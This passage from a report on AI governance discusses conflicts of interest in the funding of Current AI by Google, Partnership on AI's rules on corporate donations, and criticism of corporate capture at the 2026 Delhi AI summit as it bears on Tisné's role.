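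Corporate money raises a separate concern because Google helps to fund Current AI, which plans to support audits of AI models, and Google makes some of the most widely used models. Bdeir told TechCrunch that the backers are "not investors, they're funders". That answers the worry that they expect a profit, but a company that wants no return on a gift can still care a great deal about how auditors will judge its products. Partnership on AI, which has faced this problem for longer, takes its primary corporate funding only as general support so that no company can attach money to a particular programme, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This rule limits the influence a donor can gain through a grant, but does less to limit influence through a seat on the board.

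Searches found no named critic who objects specifically to Tisné's combination of posts. The nearest criticism is of the summits. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, report that the 2026 Delhi summit drew complaints of corporate capture and of civil society groups being physically shut out, despite 600,000 participants. These complaints concern a different event, but they bear on Tisné's role in Paris, where he had the kind of access that those groups lacked. Without knowing how much the AI Collaborative gave, it is impossible to judge how far its money helped to secure that access.
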